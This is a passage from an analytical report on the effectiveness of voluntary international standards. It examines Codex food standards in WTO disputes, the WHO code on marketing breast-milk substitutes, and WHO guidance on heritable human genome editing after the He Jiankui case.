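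Klotz argues that the agreement turned voluntary Codex standards into "de facto legally binding rules" for market access. Pereira (2008), in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, goes further and argues that WTO rulings have made it "virtually impossible" for national regulators to set higher levels of protection. The disputes over beef hormones and GM crops do not support a claim that strong.

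#### Beef hormones

Since 1989, the EU has refused meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, which ranchers in the United States and Canada use widely. In July 1995, Codex voted 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions, to adopt standards allowing five of these hormones. The United States and Canada filed WTO complaints against the EU the following year.

The first panel to hear the case decided that a measure "based on" a Codex standard had to conform to it. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading. It held that "based on" was a looser requirement, that governments had not agreed to make Codex standards binding, and that choosing a higher level of protection was a right in itself. The EU still lost, because its risk assessment did not support the ban. The studies it relied on covered the general cancer risk from hormones and did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle.

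The EU kept the ban anyway. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against European exports worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada against a smaller amount. After commissioning more research, the EU rewrote its law in 2003 to ban one hormone permanently and five others provisionally. In 2008 the Appellate Body could not settle whether the new law complied. The following year the EU agreed to let in more high-quality beef from untreated cattle, and the United States agreed to phase out its extra duties in return.

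The ban thus cost European exporters money for years, but the WTO never forced the EU to accept the meat. Instead, some American ranchers raised cattle without hormones so that they could sell to Europe, and the US government set up a programme to verify how the cattle were raised. The ranchers were responding to the European ban, since the Codex standards would have allowed the hormones.

#### Genetically modified crops

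The EU approved no new GM crops between 1999 and 2003, although companies had applications pending. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003, two months before Codex adopted its guideline. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had caused undue delay. It also found that six member states had banned EU-approved crops without a risk assessment that justified the bans.

The panel based its ruling on the EU's delays and on the lack of risk assessments for the national bans, so the new Codex guideline had little bearing on the result. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it did not object to the EU's requirement for approval before sale. The EU had already resumed approvals in 2004, after passing new legislation. It has since approved many GM crops for import but very few for cultivation, and a 2015 law lets member states ban cultivation for reasons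 other than safety. At most, the dispute pushed the EU to decide on applications, but it did not oblige European farmers to grow the crops or supermarkets to stock them.

#### ISO standards and the sardine case

A parallel WTO agreement, on technical barriers to trade, covers most other product rules, including labels and technical specifications. ISO standards gain weight in trade law mainly through this agreement. Governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If a regulation with such an aim follows an international standard, tribunals presume it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The agreement does not designate ISO as the SPS Agreement designates Codex, so the parties can dispute whether a particular standard counts.

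Codex standards can count under this agreement too, and one did lead the EU to change a rule. European law reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, which kept Peru from selling a related fish under that name. The Codex standard allowed the name with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". The Appellate Body ruled for Peru in 2002, and the EU amended its law the next year. European governments could make this change with little difficulty, but accepting hormone-treated beef would have meant defending it to a hostile public, and they preferred to bear the retaliation.

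### The ractopamine vote

Once a Codex standard could help a country win a trade dispute, members had more reason to fight over the text. Klotz compiled attendance records from more than 850 Codex committee meetings between 1963 and 2015. The number of participating countries and organisations and the size of their delegations rose considerably after 1995. The analysis is only descriptive, so attendance might have grown even without the SPS Agreement. But earlier studies that Klotz cites, based on interviews and committee reports, found that members had more difficulty reaching consensus after 1995.

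The most contentious case was ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle put on more lean meat. Farmers in the United States and Brazil used it, while the EU and China banned it. A joint FAO and WHO expert committee proposed residue limits it considered safe, but European scientists objected that the main human study involved only six men. Codex members argued for several years without reaching consensus. In July 2012 they adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions. If one supporter had voted the other way, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed.

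Few governments would have fought so hard over purely advisory limits. Exporting countries wanted a standard they could cite at the WTO, and importing countries with bans wanted to avoid defending them there. The vote also made it harder to present the standard as international scientific agreement, which is much of the reason for giving Codex texts legal weight.

The EU and China kept their bans after Codex adopted the limits, and Russia tightened its controls on ractopamine within months of the vote. Some large American meat companies later moved away from the drug, largely so that they could sell to China, which accepted no residues even though Codex had declared small ones acceptable. Smithfield stopped using it in much of its production in 2013, and JBS USA and Tyson told their pig suppliers to stop using it in 2019 and 2020.

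### Evidence of uptake

The disputes attract the most attention but involve a small share of Codex texts. *Is Codex Alimentarius All Talk?* looked at more routine influence by tracing two texts through national laws around the world. These were the general standard on food additives, which lists permitted additives and how much of each a food may contain, and the 2005 guidelines on vitamin and mineral supplements. It found that the influence of Codex standards on national rules was "neither automatic nor uniform".

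Laos and Nicaragua referred directly to the Codex list in their rules on additives, and China adopted a standard in 2007 that followed much of it. The United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea kept their own systems. The United States had long banned cyclamates, a group of sweeteners, but did not block their inclusion in the Codex standard, apparently because it saw no need to change its own law to match. Congo and Eritrea used the EU's numbering system in their rules on additives in fish products, which suggests that a large export market can influence a country's rules more than Codex does.

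Trade pressure can work without a formal case. When South Korea proposed to ban certain food colours that international standards permitted, the United States objected and the government dropped the plan. This was a form of influence, but it left South Korea's rules less strict than the government had intended.

The supplement guidelines had less effect. They favour basing maximum doses on safety, yet Thailand and India later limited doses to nutritional needs. The labelling section closely resembles a 2002 EU directive, which is better evidence that the EU influenced Codex than the reverse. The study also searched only for Codex provisions in legislation and did not check what manufacturers put in their products.

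Codex has surveyed its members every year since 2022. Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* (2025) reports that 134 members, or 71%, replied to the 2024 survey. More than 80% of respondents, in both richer and poorer countries, said Codex texts mostly or completely met their main food safety and quality needs. Codex Alimentarius' *Use and impact of Codex standards* (2025) adds that low- and middle-income countries used the texts more than high-income countries did in every category, including legislation and training. High-income countries often treated them as secondary references.

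These answers fit the pattern in the additive study, where richer countries relied on their own systems. *Codex survey reveals feedback from members* (Food Safety News, 2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, about 80% of respondents from low- and middle-income countries said they had gained a great deal or quite a bit of knowledge from the texts, while 70% of those from high-income countries said they had gained only some. A government with its own toxicologists has less to learn from Codex and can act before Codex does.

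High-income countries were also less satisfied with how long Codex takes to produce a text. This complaint has come up repeatedly, and in 2024 drafting time was one of the most cited barriers to using Codex texts, along with a lack of money and of local capacity to implement them. Some members also cited the texts' voluntary status, which may make it hard for an official with a small budget to justify spending on them.

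The surveys are weak evidence of influence. Codex surveys governments, which helped write the texts, rather than food companies. Coverage was also incomplete at first. *Mainly positive findings from first Codex survey* (Food Safety News, 2023) reports that only 18 of 49 African members took part in 2022, and that 20 of the replies were identical because the EU had answered for some of its member states. In 2023, only 56% of the officials who replied were aware of a guideline on methods for measuring pesticide residues.

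According to Codex Alimentarius' *The use and impact of Codex texts*, the rounds also focus on a few texts adopted or revised between 2015 and 2020, so they leave out the 2003 guideline on GM plants. Case studies could show more about how countries use Codex texts. In July 2025 Codex published its first in-depth case study, on Brazil's use of a code for reducing fungal toxins in cereals, and reported significant benefits. An outside evaluation would be more convincing, since Codex was assessing its own work.

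### Cell-cultured food

To make cell-cultured meat, a company takes cells from an animal and grows them in a tank filled with nutrients, called the growth medium. It then harvests the cells and turns them into food, often mixed with plant ingredients. Possible hazards include bacteria in the tank, residues of the medium in the final product, and unwanted changes in the cells as they multiply. Codex has no text specifically for these foods. Members have proposed three, each in a different part of the organisation, but have not yet approved work on any of them.

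One proposal is for guidelines on assessing the risks of the growth medium. The committee on food additives first discussed it in 2025 and returned it for revision. Leprêtre (2025), who follows Codex for a food law blog, describes the discussion as exhaustive. In a later article, Leprêtre reports that members' positions had hardly changed when the committee met again in April 2026. The committee set up a working group led by Singapore, with China and South Korea, to reconsider the project's scope and collect information on how countries regulate growth medium ingredients. The group is taking comments until 31 December 2026, according to Codex Alimentarius' *New work proposal on the development of guidelines for food safety assessment*.

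Singapore, with China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, proposed that the committee on food hygiene write a code of practice for manufacturers of cell-cultured food. Supporters argued that Codex had a rare chance to issue guidance before national rules diverged, and that a 2023 report by FAO and WHO already contained enough science for a broad, flexible text. Opponents replied that countries had not agreed on a name for these foods, that there was no international trade in them, and that only a few regulators had any experience of them. Some members, including the EU, wanted a general framework for new ways of producing food before any code for one product. Leprêtre reports that the committee did not reach agreement but kept the proposal on its list for a later session.

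Both sides had a reasonable case. A code based on a handful of factories could suit the first companies' methods and fit later methods badly. But if Codex waits until trade is substantial, countries will already have written their own rules and companies will have built their plants to meet them. Codex would reduce the first risk by adopting a broad text and revising it as evidence comes in, although members would have to revise it faster than they usually do.

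The general framework was then delayed too. The EU proposed that Codex write principles for analysing the risks of new food sources and production systems, a category that includes cell-cultured food. Codex Alimentarius' *The Commission proves yet again that working together produces results for all* reports that in November 2025 the full commission told the proposal's backers to revise it. In July 2026 the commission discussed the revised version at length and again did not approve it.

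Supporters said the principles would help national authorities, especially in poorer countries, write their own rules. Others thought the general principles on risk analysis that Codex adopted in 2007 might already be enough. Some members feared that importing countries would use the new text to justify barriers against traditional foods that were merely unfamiliar in their markets, according to an account of the July session on the blog *Tomorrow's Food and Feed*. That fear makes sense because a government could cite the principles to defend its import rules under the SPS Agreement.

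The commission instead created a working group, chaired by the EU with six co-chairs, including India and the United States. The group will review how countries already regulate such foods, look for gaps in the 2007 principles, and report to the commission's next session, expected in July 2027. If members approve the work then, drafting will begin. The GM plant guideline took about four years from the creation of a special task force in 1999. At that pace, a text on new foods would arrive in 2031, more than ten years after cell-cultured meat was first sold.

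National regulators have made their own decisions on cell-cultured food without waiting for Codex. Singapore approved a cell-cultured chicken product from the American company Eat Just in 2020. In the United States, the FDA reviews how a company collects and grows the cells, and the Department of Agriculture inspects the processing of meat and poultry after harvest. Two companies received permission to sell chicken under this system in 2023. Israel cleared a beef product in 2024, and Australia and New Zealand approved cultured quail in 2025. Italy banned the production and sale of cell-cultured meat in 2023, and several American states have since passed bans.

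Codex still has some influence on these products through its older texts. For example, an American plant that processes cell-cultured chicken must have a HACCP plan, because the Department of Agriculture requires one of every meat and poultry plant. But no Codex text specifies which tests on cells or growth medium regulators will accept, so a company has to ask each regulator separately. In 2024 the French company Gourmey, which makes a cell-cultured foie gras, applied for approval in the EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Singapore and the United States.

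## The WHO code on marketing infant formula

WHO's 1981 *International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* is a harder test of voluntary guidance than the ICH and Codex texts, although infant formula is not a frontier technology. WHO addressed the code to companies as well as governments, and asked companies to give up profitable marketing. No international regulator can refuse a licence to a company that ignores the code, and the SPS Agreement does not mention it. Researchers also have 45 years of evidence on what companies did.

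### How the code came about

Doctors have blamed formula marketing for infant deaths since at least 1939, when Cicely Williams gave a speech in Singapore called "Milk and Murder". Poor families often mixed the powder with dirty water or thinned it to make it last. A mother who stops breastfeeding soon produces less milk, so a few free tins could leave her dependent on a product she couldn't afford. In 1977 American activists began a boycott of Nestlé, the largest manufacturer. Two years later WHO convened about 150 representatives of governments, campaign groups, universities and the industry (Lutter, Hernández-Cordero and colleagues, 2022, *Violations of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*). The participants called for an international code, which WHO drafted with UNICEF, the UN children's agency.

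WHO's Executive Board, which prepares the World Health Assembly's business, considered proposing a binding regulation. It chose a recommendation because it thought one with unanimous support would carry more moral force than a regulation that some members opposed. In May 1981 the Assembly adopted the code by 118 votes to 1, with Argentina, Japan and South Korea abstaining. The United States voted against it, objecting that WHO should not regulate commerce and that the code conflicted with American protections for free speech and competition. The Board had given up legal force without winning over the United States, which could have opted out of a regulation anyway. But some of the 118 might have voted differently on a binding text.

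The code allows companies to sell formula but restricts how they promote it. They should not advertise it to the public, give mothers free samples or gifts, offer discounts in shops, or send sales staff to talk to mothers. They should not promote it in clinics or reward health workers for recommending it, and any product information they give health workers should be scientific and factual. Labels must say that breastfeeding is better and must not show pictures of babies. The Assembly has since tightened these rules through resolutions, including one in 1994 that extended a ban on free or cheap supplies to every part of the health system.

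Governments are supposed to put all this into national law. But the code also makes companies responsible for their own conduct, whatever governments do.

### Uptake in national law

WHO, UNICEF and the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN) publish regular reports on national laws. IBFAN's member groups have campaigned against formula marketing since 1979, and its legal centre helped analyse the laws for the 2016 report, *Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*. Anyone can check the results, because the laws are public.

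| Year | Countries with some legal measure | Countries in the strictest category |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 103 | 37 |
| 2016 | 135 | 39 |
| 2020 | 136 | 25 |
| 2022 | 144 | 32 |
| 2024 | 146 | 33 |

The figures in the first two rows were reported by Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine. WHO, UNICEF and IBFAN's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2020) gives the total for 2020, and *Implementation of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (Ching, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2024 figures. The latest edition, WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), again covers 194 countries. It reportedly puts 37 in the strictest category and lists 46 as having no legal measures.

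The apparent fall after 2016 comes mostly from a change of method. The earlier reports counted laws that included all the code's provisions, while the later ones score each law out of 100 and count those with at least 75. The rise since 2020 is real but slow. After more than four decades, about three-quarters of countries have put at least part of the code into law, but fewer than one in five have a law that scores 75 or more. Industry lobbying is one reason. The Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes: National implementation of the International Code* (2024), from a partnership led by UNICEF and WHO, highlights cases of manufacturers interfering with governments' efforts to restrict marketing.

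The scores also cover only the content of the law, not its enforcement. Ethiopia banned advertising of infant formula in 2016. Laillou, Gerba and colleagues (2020), in *Is the legal framework by itself enough for successful WHO code implementation?*, found that inspectors there used general checklists with no questions about marketing and had not reported a single breach. Yet 41% of the 110 mothers the team interviewed in Addis Ababa had seen advertising for breast-milk substitutes in the previous six months. Most of the researchers work for UNICEF or the Ethiopian authorities, so some of them were criticising their own government's enforcement.

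### What companies do

The broadest evidence on marketing comes from Lutter and colleagues, who combined surveys from eight countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Of 3,124 mothers of children under two, 64% reported seeing or receiving some promotion in the previous six months, ranging from 18% in Nigeria to 87% in Chile. About 7% had received a free sample. Of the 862 health workers interviewed, 21% said a company representative had contacted them at their clinic. Researchers found promotions in 63% of 389 shops. The share was above 90% in Mexico, Panama, Thailand and Uruguay, and zero in Nigeria and the Philippines.

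One of the study's authors works at WHO, and health ministries ran or approved five of the surveys with help from UN agencies. A contractor for the Access to Nutrition Initiative (ATNI), a non-profit that rates food companies, ran the surveys in Nigeria, the Philippines and Thailand with a shorter questionnaire. The shorter questionnaire probably does not explain the good results in Nigeria and the Philippines, because Thailand had some of the worst results.

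These surveys show that companies often break the code, but not whether they market less than they would have without it. There are no comparable surveys from before 1981. The products that companies choose to advertise are better evidence. Manufacturers sell infant formula for use from birth, follow-on formula from about six months, and toddler milk (also called growing-up milk) from about one to three years. Many national laws cover only products for the first 12 months.

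Ecuador has such a law. In *Assessing Compliance*, Tello, Silva-Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 330 mothers, 66 health workers and 44 shops in the country's two largest cities in 2021. They also paid an agency to monitor the national media for three months. Some of them are affiliated with UNICEF or an IBFAN group, but their findings are more favourable to the law than campaigners might expect. The agency recorded 3,940 advertisements, mostly on television, at an estimated cost of $1.9 million, and none was for infant formula. Toddler milk accounted for 43%, and the rest were for other milks and foods for young children. The shops had no promotions for infant formula either.

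This is probably the clearest sign of a change in practice. Companies that spend so heavily on advertising toddler milk would presumably advertise infant formula too if nothing stopped them. But the change was partial, because 5 of the 18 promotional items researchers found inside clinics were for infant formula. Outside clinics, 91% of mothers had still noticed promotions for baby milks or feeding products.

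ATNI's company scores are much less favourable. Governments and philanthropies fund ATNI, which compares companies' written policies and actual marketing with the code. ATNI's *BMS Index 2024* (2024) rated 18 companies that together hold, by ATNI's estimate, 76% of the world market. FrieslandCampina, a Dutch dairy company, came first with 37 out of 100. Danone and Nestlé scored between 20 and 33, and Abbott and Reckitt scored below 10.

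The large companies did worse on conduct than these totals suggest. ATNI's *Danone Scorecard BMS Index 2024* (2026) gives Danone 8.3% for its marketing in four countries, and ATNI's *Nestlé Scorecard BMS Index 2024* (2026) gives Nestlé 6.6% in five. Their policies must therefore have raised their overall scores, as one would expect if they complied mainly on paper. The low marketing scores could also reflect ATNI's choice of countries, since it examined only a few.

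It is hard to tell whether companies are improving. Danone's score rose from 46% in 2018 to 68% in 2021, according to NutraIngredients' *Danone tops responsible marketing list* (2021). It then fell below 34%, but ATNI had changed its method, as a spokesperson explained in NutraIngredients' *Danone, Nestlé, Kraft Heinz baby food ‘unfit for promotion’* (2024). The earlier rise is more informative, and Danone had a commercial reason to want a good score. B Lab, which awards the "B Corp" label for social and environmental performance, initially used the 2021 index to decide whether certain formula makers were eligible, according to its *Danone Nutricia S.R.L. Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes Disclosure*. Such a requirement can only influence companies that want the label.

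### Whether national law makes the difference

If the code works mainly through legislation, companies should promote formula less where the law is stricter. Lutter and colleagues compared the laws of eight countries with a combined measure of violations. Stricter laws generally went with fewer violations, but with so few countries the relationship was not statistically significant. The exceptions suggest that enforcement matters as much as the text. Panama and the Philippines both had relatively strict laws, yet promotions were common in Panamanian shops and absent from Philippine ones. Lutter and colleagues attribute the results in Nigeria and the Philippines to strong monitoring, and cite anecdotal reports of poor enforcement in Panama. In Thailand, researchers collected the data only months after the law was passed, perhaps too soon for companies to have adjusted.

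Two other studies looked at sales. Both were written mostly by people who work for UNICEF or Alive & Thrive, an initiative that promotes breastfeeding and supports stricter laws, but the sales data come from commercial market research firms.

In the East Asian study, Ching, Nguyen and colleagues compared the legal scores of 11 countries in East Asia and the Pacific with the amount of formula sold per child in 2019. The Philippines, which scored 85 out of 100, sold 9 kg of infant formula per child. Japan sold 33 kg and Australia 54 kg, and neither had a relevant law at the time. In a linear fit, the legal scores accounted for about 30% of the variation in sales of infant, follow-on and special formulas (R² of about 0.3), and almost none of the variation in sales of toddler milk.

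An R² of 0.3 is weak evidence with so few countries. Even if law and sales were unrelated, a sample of 11 countries would produce a value at least that high about one time in twelve. The analysis also did not adjust for income, which is a bigger problem. The Philippines and Vietnam, which had the strictest laws, were also the only lower-middle-income countries in the group, while four of the five countries without a law were rich. Families with little money buy less formula regardless of the law. Australia's sales figure is probably too high as well, because shoppers there bought large amounts of formula to send to China.

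There was no relationship between countries' laws and their sales of toddler milk. One would expect little relationship if laws reduce sales of the products they cover, because only the Philippines and Thailand had laws that covered milk for children up to three. But the result may also arise because toddler milk sales depend on income in a different way, since toddler milk is popular in several middle-income countries in South-East Asia and less so in some rich ones.

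*Law matters* (Ching, Sethi and colleagues, 2023) instead compared products within the same country in South Asia, which removes some of the problem with income. Infant formula sold in smaller volumes than milks for older children in Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka, but not in Pakistan. *Law matters* suggests that this is because laws usually cover infant formula more fully, but it includes no statistical tests. A simpler possible explanation is that toddler milk, which is for children aged one to three, has more potential customers than a product for the first six or twelve months.

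Correlations like these can identify a pattern worth investigating but cannot show how much formula a country would have bought under a different law. A stronger study could use the East Asian sales data, which start in 2005, to compare how sales changed in Thailand after its 2017 law with how they changed over the same period in Malaysia, which had no law.

The same caution applies to breastfeeding rates. *World Breastfeeding Week* (2026), from PMNCH, a maternal and child health partnership hosted by WHO, reports that 54% of babies are exclusively breastfed in countries with strict laws, compared with 24% in countries with none. These countries also differ in income, maternity leave and help for new mothers. Global Issues' *Mothers still lack support to breastfeed, UN warns* (2026) reports that breastfeeding is increasing worldwide, but the code is only one possible reason.

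### The companies' case

Formula makers say they already restrain their marketing. Nestlé agreed in 1984 to apply the code in developing countries, and activists called off their boycott. The activists resumed it four years later, accusing the company of supplying hospitals with free formula. Nestlé and Danone now say they don't promote formula for babies under six months anywhere, or under 12 months in countries with high child mortality or malnutrition. Both promise to obey national law where it is stricter.

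By this standard they comply with the code far better than ATNI's scores suggest. ATNI includes products for children up to three, and its *BMS Index 2024* (2024) applies a "geographic penalty" to policy scores, so a company can follow its own rules and local law and still score low. Food Business Gulf reported that FrieslandCampina responded to the 2024 index by saying that it showed a high level of compliance with local regulations and company policies. But ATNI states that it does not assess compliance with local law, so the index cannot support that part of the claim.

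Companies also have a reasonable objection to how the code has grown. The 1981 text defines a breast-milk substitute as a food marketed or otherwise represented as a partial or total replacement for breast milk. Manufacturers long argued that this covered infant formula but not toddler milk, because one-year-olds drink it as part of a mixed diet. In 2016 the Assembly welcomed WHO guidance that explicitly included milks for children up to three. From a company's point of view, this applied the code to a large and growing market that had barely existed when states voted in 1981.

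WHO replies that it recommends breastfeeding for two years or more, so milk sold for a one-year-old does replace breast milk. It also considers toddler milk unnecessary. The stronger argument is that companies often sell infant formula, follow-on formula and toddler milk in similar packaging, numbered 1, 2 and 3, so an advertisement for toddler milk also promotes infant formula. The shift in Ecuador is therefore much less valuable to public health than the absence of infant formula advertisements suggests.

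Australia's experience shows the limits of letting formula companies regulate their own marketing. Manufacturers and importers there had a voluntary agreement not to advertise formula for babies under 12 months. They needed permission from the competition regulator, because rivals who agree to restrict their marketing may break competition law. In 2025 the regulator refused to renew that permission. According to Ching, Nguyen and colleagues, it doubted that a voluntary agreement was effective, criticised the agreement's narrow scope and poor coverage of digital marketing, and recommended that the government consider binding rules.

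### Marketing online

The code's ban on advertising to the public is broad enough to cover the internet, but its drafters were thinking of posters, broadcasts and sales staff visiting maternity wards. Online marketing is harder for inspectors to detect than a poster in a shop, because an advertisement may appear only on one pregnant woman's phone, and a mother who is paid to recommend a brand may look like any other parent sharing advice. Advertisements can also come from abroad, where a country's officials have no authority over the seller.

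Tello and colleagues report that the share of mothers in Ecuador who had seen formula marketing on social media rose from 5% in 2016 to 60% in 2021. In three months, the country's five largest pharmacy chains published 97 posts about products covered by the code, all advertising savings or special offers. Digital platforms accounted for 61% of the breaches that ATNI recorded for its 2024 index. Even Nigeria, where researchers found no promotions in shops, lacked adequate monitoring of online retailers, according to Lutter and colleagues.

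WHO responded slowly to digital marketing. The Assembly asked for a report on it in 2020, and WHO published guidance for governments in 2023, long after companies had started advertising on social media. The guidance is voluntary. The Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Regulating Digital Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* says fewer than 20% of countries explicitly ban promotion on digital platforms. In a 2025 resolution, WHO's member states acknowledged that governments need technical help to write and enforce such rules.

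## WHO guidance on editing the genes of human embryos

With the formula code, WHO asked companies to give up marketing that they already did. When it turned to the editing of human embryos in December 2018, one scientist had gone ahead and a few others might follow, but there was no industry to restrain. Such guidance works if no one else goes ahead, but other scientists might have held back anyway, because many countries already prohibited the practice.

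### The first edited babies

Genome editing means changing DNA at a chosen place. In the best-known method, CRISPR-Cas9, a guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable the gene or copy in a sequence that researchers have supplied. Doctors already treat patients this way. The FDA approved the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle cell disease, in December 2023. A patient's children don't inherit changes made to the patient's blood cells. In heritable editing, however, researchers edit an embryo at its earliest stage and a doctor places it in a womb. The child may then carry the change in every cell, including eggs or sperm, and pass it on.

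Embryo editing has two main technical problems. The enzyme may cut DNA in the wrong place, and the edit may change only some of the embryo's cells, which is known as mosaicism. Many couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease also have a safer option, which is to create several embryos by IVF, test them and implant one without the disease. This doesn't work for a small number of couples whose embryos would all be affected. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* adds that patients treated with gene editing can still pass the original mutation to their children, and that there are more such patients each year.

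In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, because their father had HIV. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (Borham, Elgarhy et al., 2026) points out that doctors already had safer ways to prevent transmission. The girls were therefore exposed to the risks of editing for little medical benefit.

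The organisers of an international summit in 2015 said that nobody should attempt heritable editing until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was a consensus in favour (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). He Jiankui went ahead anyway, and the ethics committee at the institution involved did not follow the rules. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

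### WHO's statement and framework

WHO set up a committee of 18 experts within weeks of the announcement. Its co-chairs were Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the FDA, and Edwin Cameron, a South African judge. WHO asked the committee for advice on governance and left safety and efficacy to a separate commission convened by American and British scientific academies. The committee therefore never said how safe heritable editing would have to be before anyone could try it.

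The committee first met in March 2019 and agreed that clinical use would be irresponsible for now. In July WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made this official policy. WHO's *Human genome editing* quotes him as saying it would be "irresponsible at this time for anyone to proceed" with clinical applications. He Jiankui was no longer the only concern by August, when Tedros said that some scientists had announced their wish to edit embryos "and bring them to term", according to RAPS's *WHO launches registry for gene editing studies*.

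The committee declined to call for a moratorium, although prominent scientists had just called for one. Axios' *World Health Organization calls for strong gene editing framework* reports Hamburg's explanation that the committee's mandate was to find the best overall framework for responsible stewardship, and that it would discuss a moratorium over the next 18 months. In August Tedros went further. The WHO news digest *Public health round-up* reports that he said countries should halt clinical work on germline editing until they had properly considered its technical and ethical implications. This was close to a moratorium in substance, but it had no signatories, end date or procedure for lifting it.

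The committee published its main guidance, WHO's *Human genome editing*, in July 2021. It describes about a dozen kinds of tool that a government or institution could use, including legislation, moratoria, court rulings, conditions on research grants, patent licences, professional self-regulation and rules set by journals. Seven scenarios then show how the tools might be combined. One concerns a trial of heritable editing, and another "unscrupulous entrepreneurs and clinics" that add such editing to fertility treatment.

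On heritable editing, the framework consists largely of questions for governments, starting with whether they will permit clinical research. If they don't, the questions include what the penalties are, how anyone would discover a violation, and whether a researcher can escape the rules by working abroad. If they do, the questions include who will follow the health of the children, and perhaps of their descendants. The committee wrote that it "encourages but cannot mandate" a coordinated global approach.

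The questions in WHO's framework are the right ones, but a government can take them seriously and still reach almost any answer. In 2024, South Africa's research ethics council published guidelines that set out a regulated route for research on heritable editing and anticipated possible clinical use. It revoked them in July 2025. Borham and colleagues attribute the reversal to criticism from academics and to thin consultation, which had included only research ethics committees. Neither decision clearly departed from WHO's framework, which leaves the choice to each country.

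WHO's committee also recommended that a suitable body review the framework at least every three years, so the first review would have been due by mid-2024. Borham and colleagues found that no review had appeared by the end of 2025.

### How far the registry is used

WHO launched its registry of human genome editing research in August 2019. The committee considered failure to register relevant work a "fundamental violation" of responsible science, according to WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry*. Hamburg hoped funders and publishers would enforce registration by refusing to fund or publish unregistered studies.

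Researchers cannot register a study in WHO's registry of human genome editing trials. WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry* (2020) explains that it searches the records of existing clinical trial registries for terms such as "gene editing" and "CRISPR". Leading medical journals already required researchers to register trials in one of those registries. WHO has therefore made the trials easier to find, but the trials it lists would probably have been on the public record anyway.

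The filter also misses some trials. Jurić, Zlatin and Marušić (2022), in *Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials*, searched the registry in November 2020 and checked it against two published reviews. They identified 81 genuine trials, 13 of which they found only through the reviews, so the filter had missed about one in six. The records were often incomplete too. Only 13 of the 81 gave the number or date of an ethics approval, and 33 did not name the editing tool.

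More recent counts are hard to interpret. Borham and colleagues report 93 studies registered since 2015, 48 of them from 2021 or later. That leaves 45 for 2015 to 2020, but Jurić and colleagues had found 68 genuine trials in the registry by late 2020. A few of those may have been older than 2015, but most of the gap probably comes from different search terms. The number of trials in the registry is a poor measure of how much editing research is going on or how willing scientists are to disclose it.

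The registry has recorded almost nothing about heritable editing. Only one of the trials that Jurić and colleagues examined involved embryos. It was He Jiankui's, which the Chinese registry listed as withdrawn. The others treated patients, mostly for cancer. WHO planned to add laboratory research on embryos in a second phase, which its description of the registry still puts in the future. This research matters most for heritable editing now, because it would have to succeed before anyone attempted another pregnancy.

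### What has restrained scientists and companies

He Jiankui's experiment remains the only publicly known case in which edited embryos led to births, according to *Build-A-Baby*, an article in the University of Southern California magazine Viterbi Conversations in Ethics. Secret attempts are possible, but eight years without another announcement suggests that something has deterred people.

National rules are the most obvious explanation. A survey of 106 countries in 2020, which WHO's committee used, found relevant policy documents in 96.

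| Policy in 2020 | Laboratory editing only | Editing for reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 11 | 0 |
| Prohibited | 19 | 70 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 4 | 5 |
| Unclear | 6 | 3 |
| No relevant information | 56 | 18 |

The survey included guidelines and codes as well as legislation, so not every prohibition it counted carries a penalty. But the survey predates WHO's framework by a year, and many of the bans are far older. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, forbids heritable changes to the genome and binds the countries that have ratified it.

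In the United States, a clause in the annual spending law bars the FDA from considering any application for a trial with heritably modified embryos. A company cannot lawfully start such a trial without FDA clearance, so the clause works as a ban as long as Congress renews it. Congress first passed it in 2015, three years before WHO formed its committee. NPR (2025) reports that some observers think the rules could change because the Trump administration supports deregulation and IVF.

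China at first relied on a general law against unlicensed medical practice. After the He Jiankui case, it amended its civil code and criminal law to ban implanting edited human embryos. WHO was discussing governance in the same years, but the scandal alone had given China ample reason to act. China's main state research funder also refuses to pay for heritable editing.

The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov openly wanted to follow He Jiankui. He proposed to correct a gene that causes deafness and said parents should decide whether to go ahead. Zou and colleagues report that he has not gone ahead because the Russian authorities have not approved it. WHO's statement may have made it easier for officials to withhold approval, which is a plausible way for such guidance to matter. But the decision was theirs, and they could have refused on their own judgement.

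Journals are a weaker barrier than Hamburg hoped. In 2015, when a team led by the Chinese scientist Huang Junjiu first edited human embryos in the laboratory, *Nature* and *Science* rejected its paper, but *Protein & Cell* published it. The team had used nonviable embryos and broken no widely accepted rule, but the rejections still didn't keep its work from becoming famous. Journals have even less influence over a company that is seeking customers rather than publications.

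Professional societies have taken different positions on heritable editing. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved it from the "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted", which some critics thought was a step towards allowing it. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two other associations, one of which represents companies, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Companies that edit patients' cells have a commercial reason to support a moratorium, since another scandal could damage their field.

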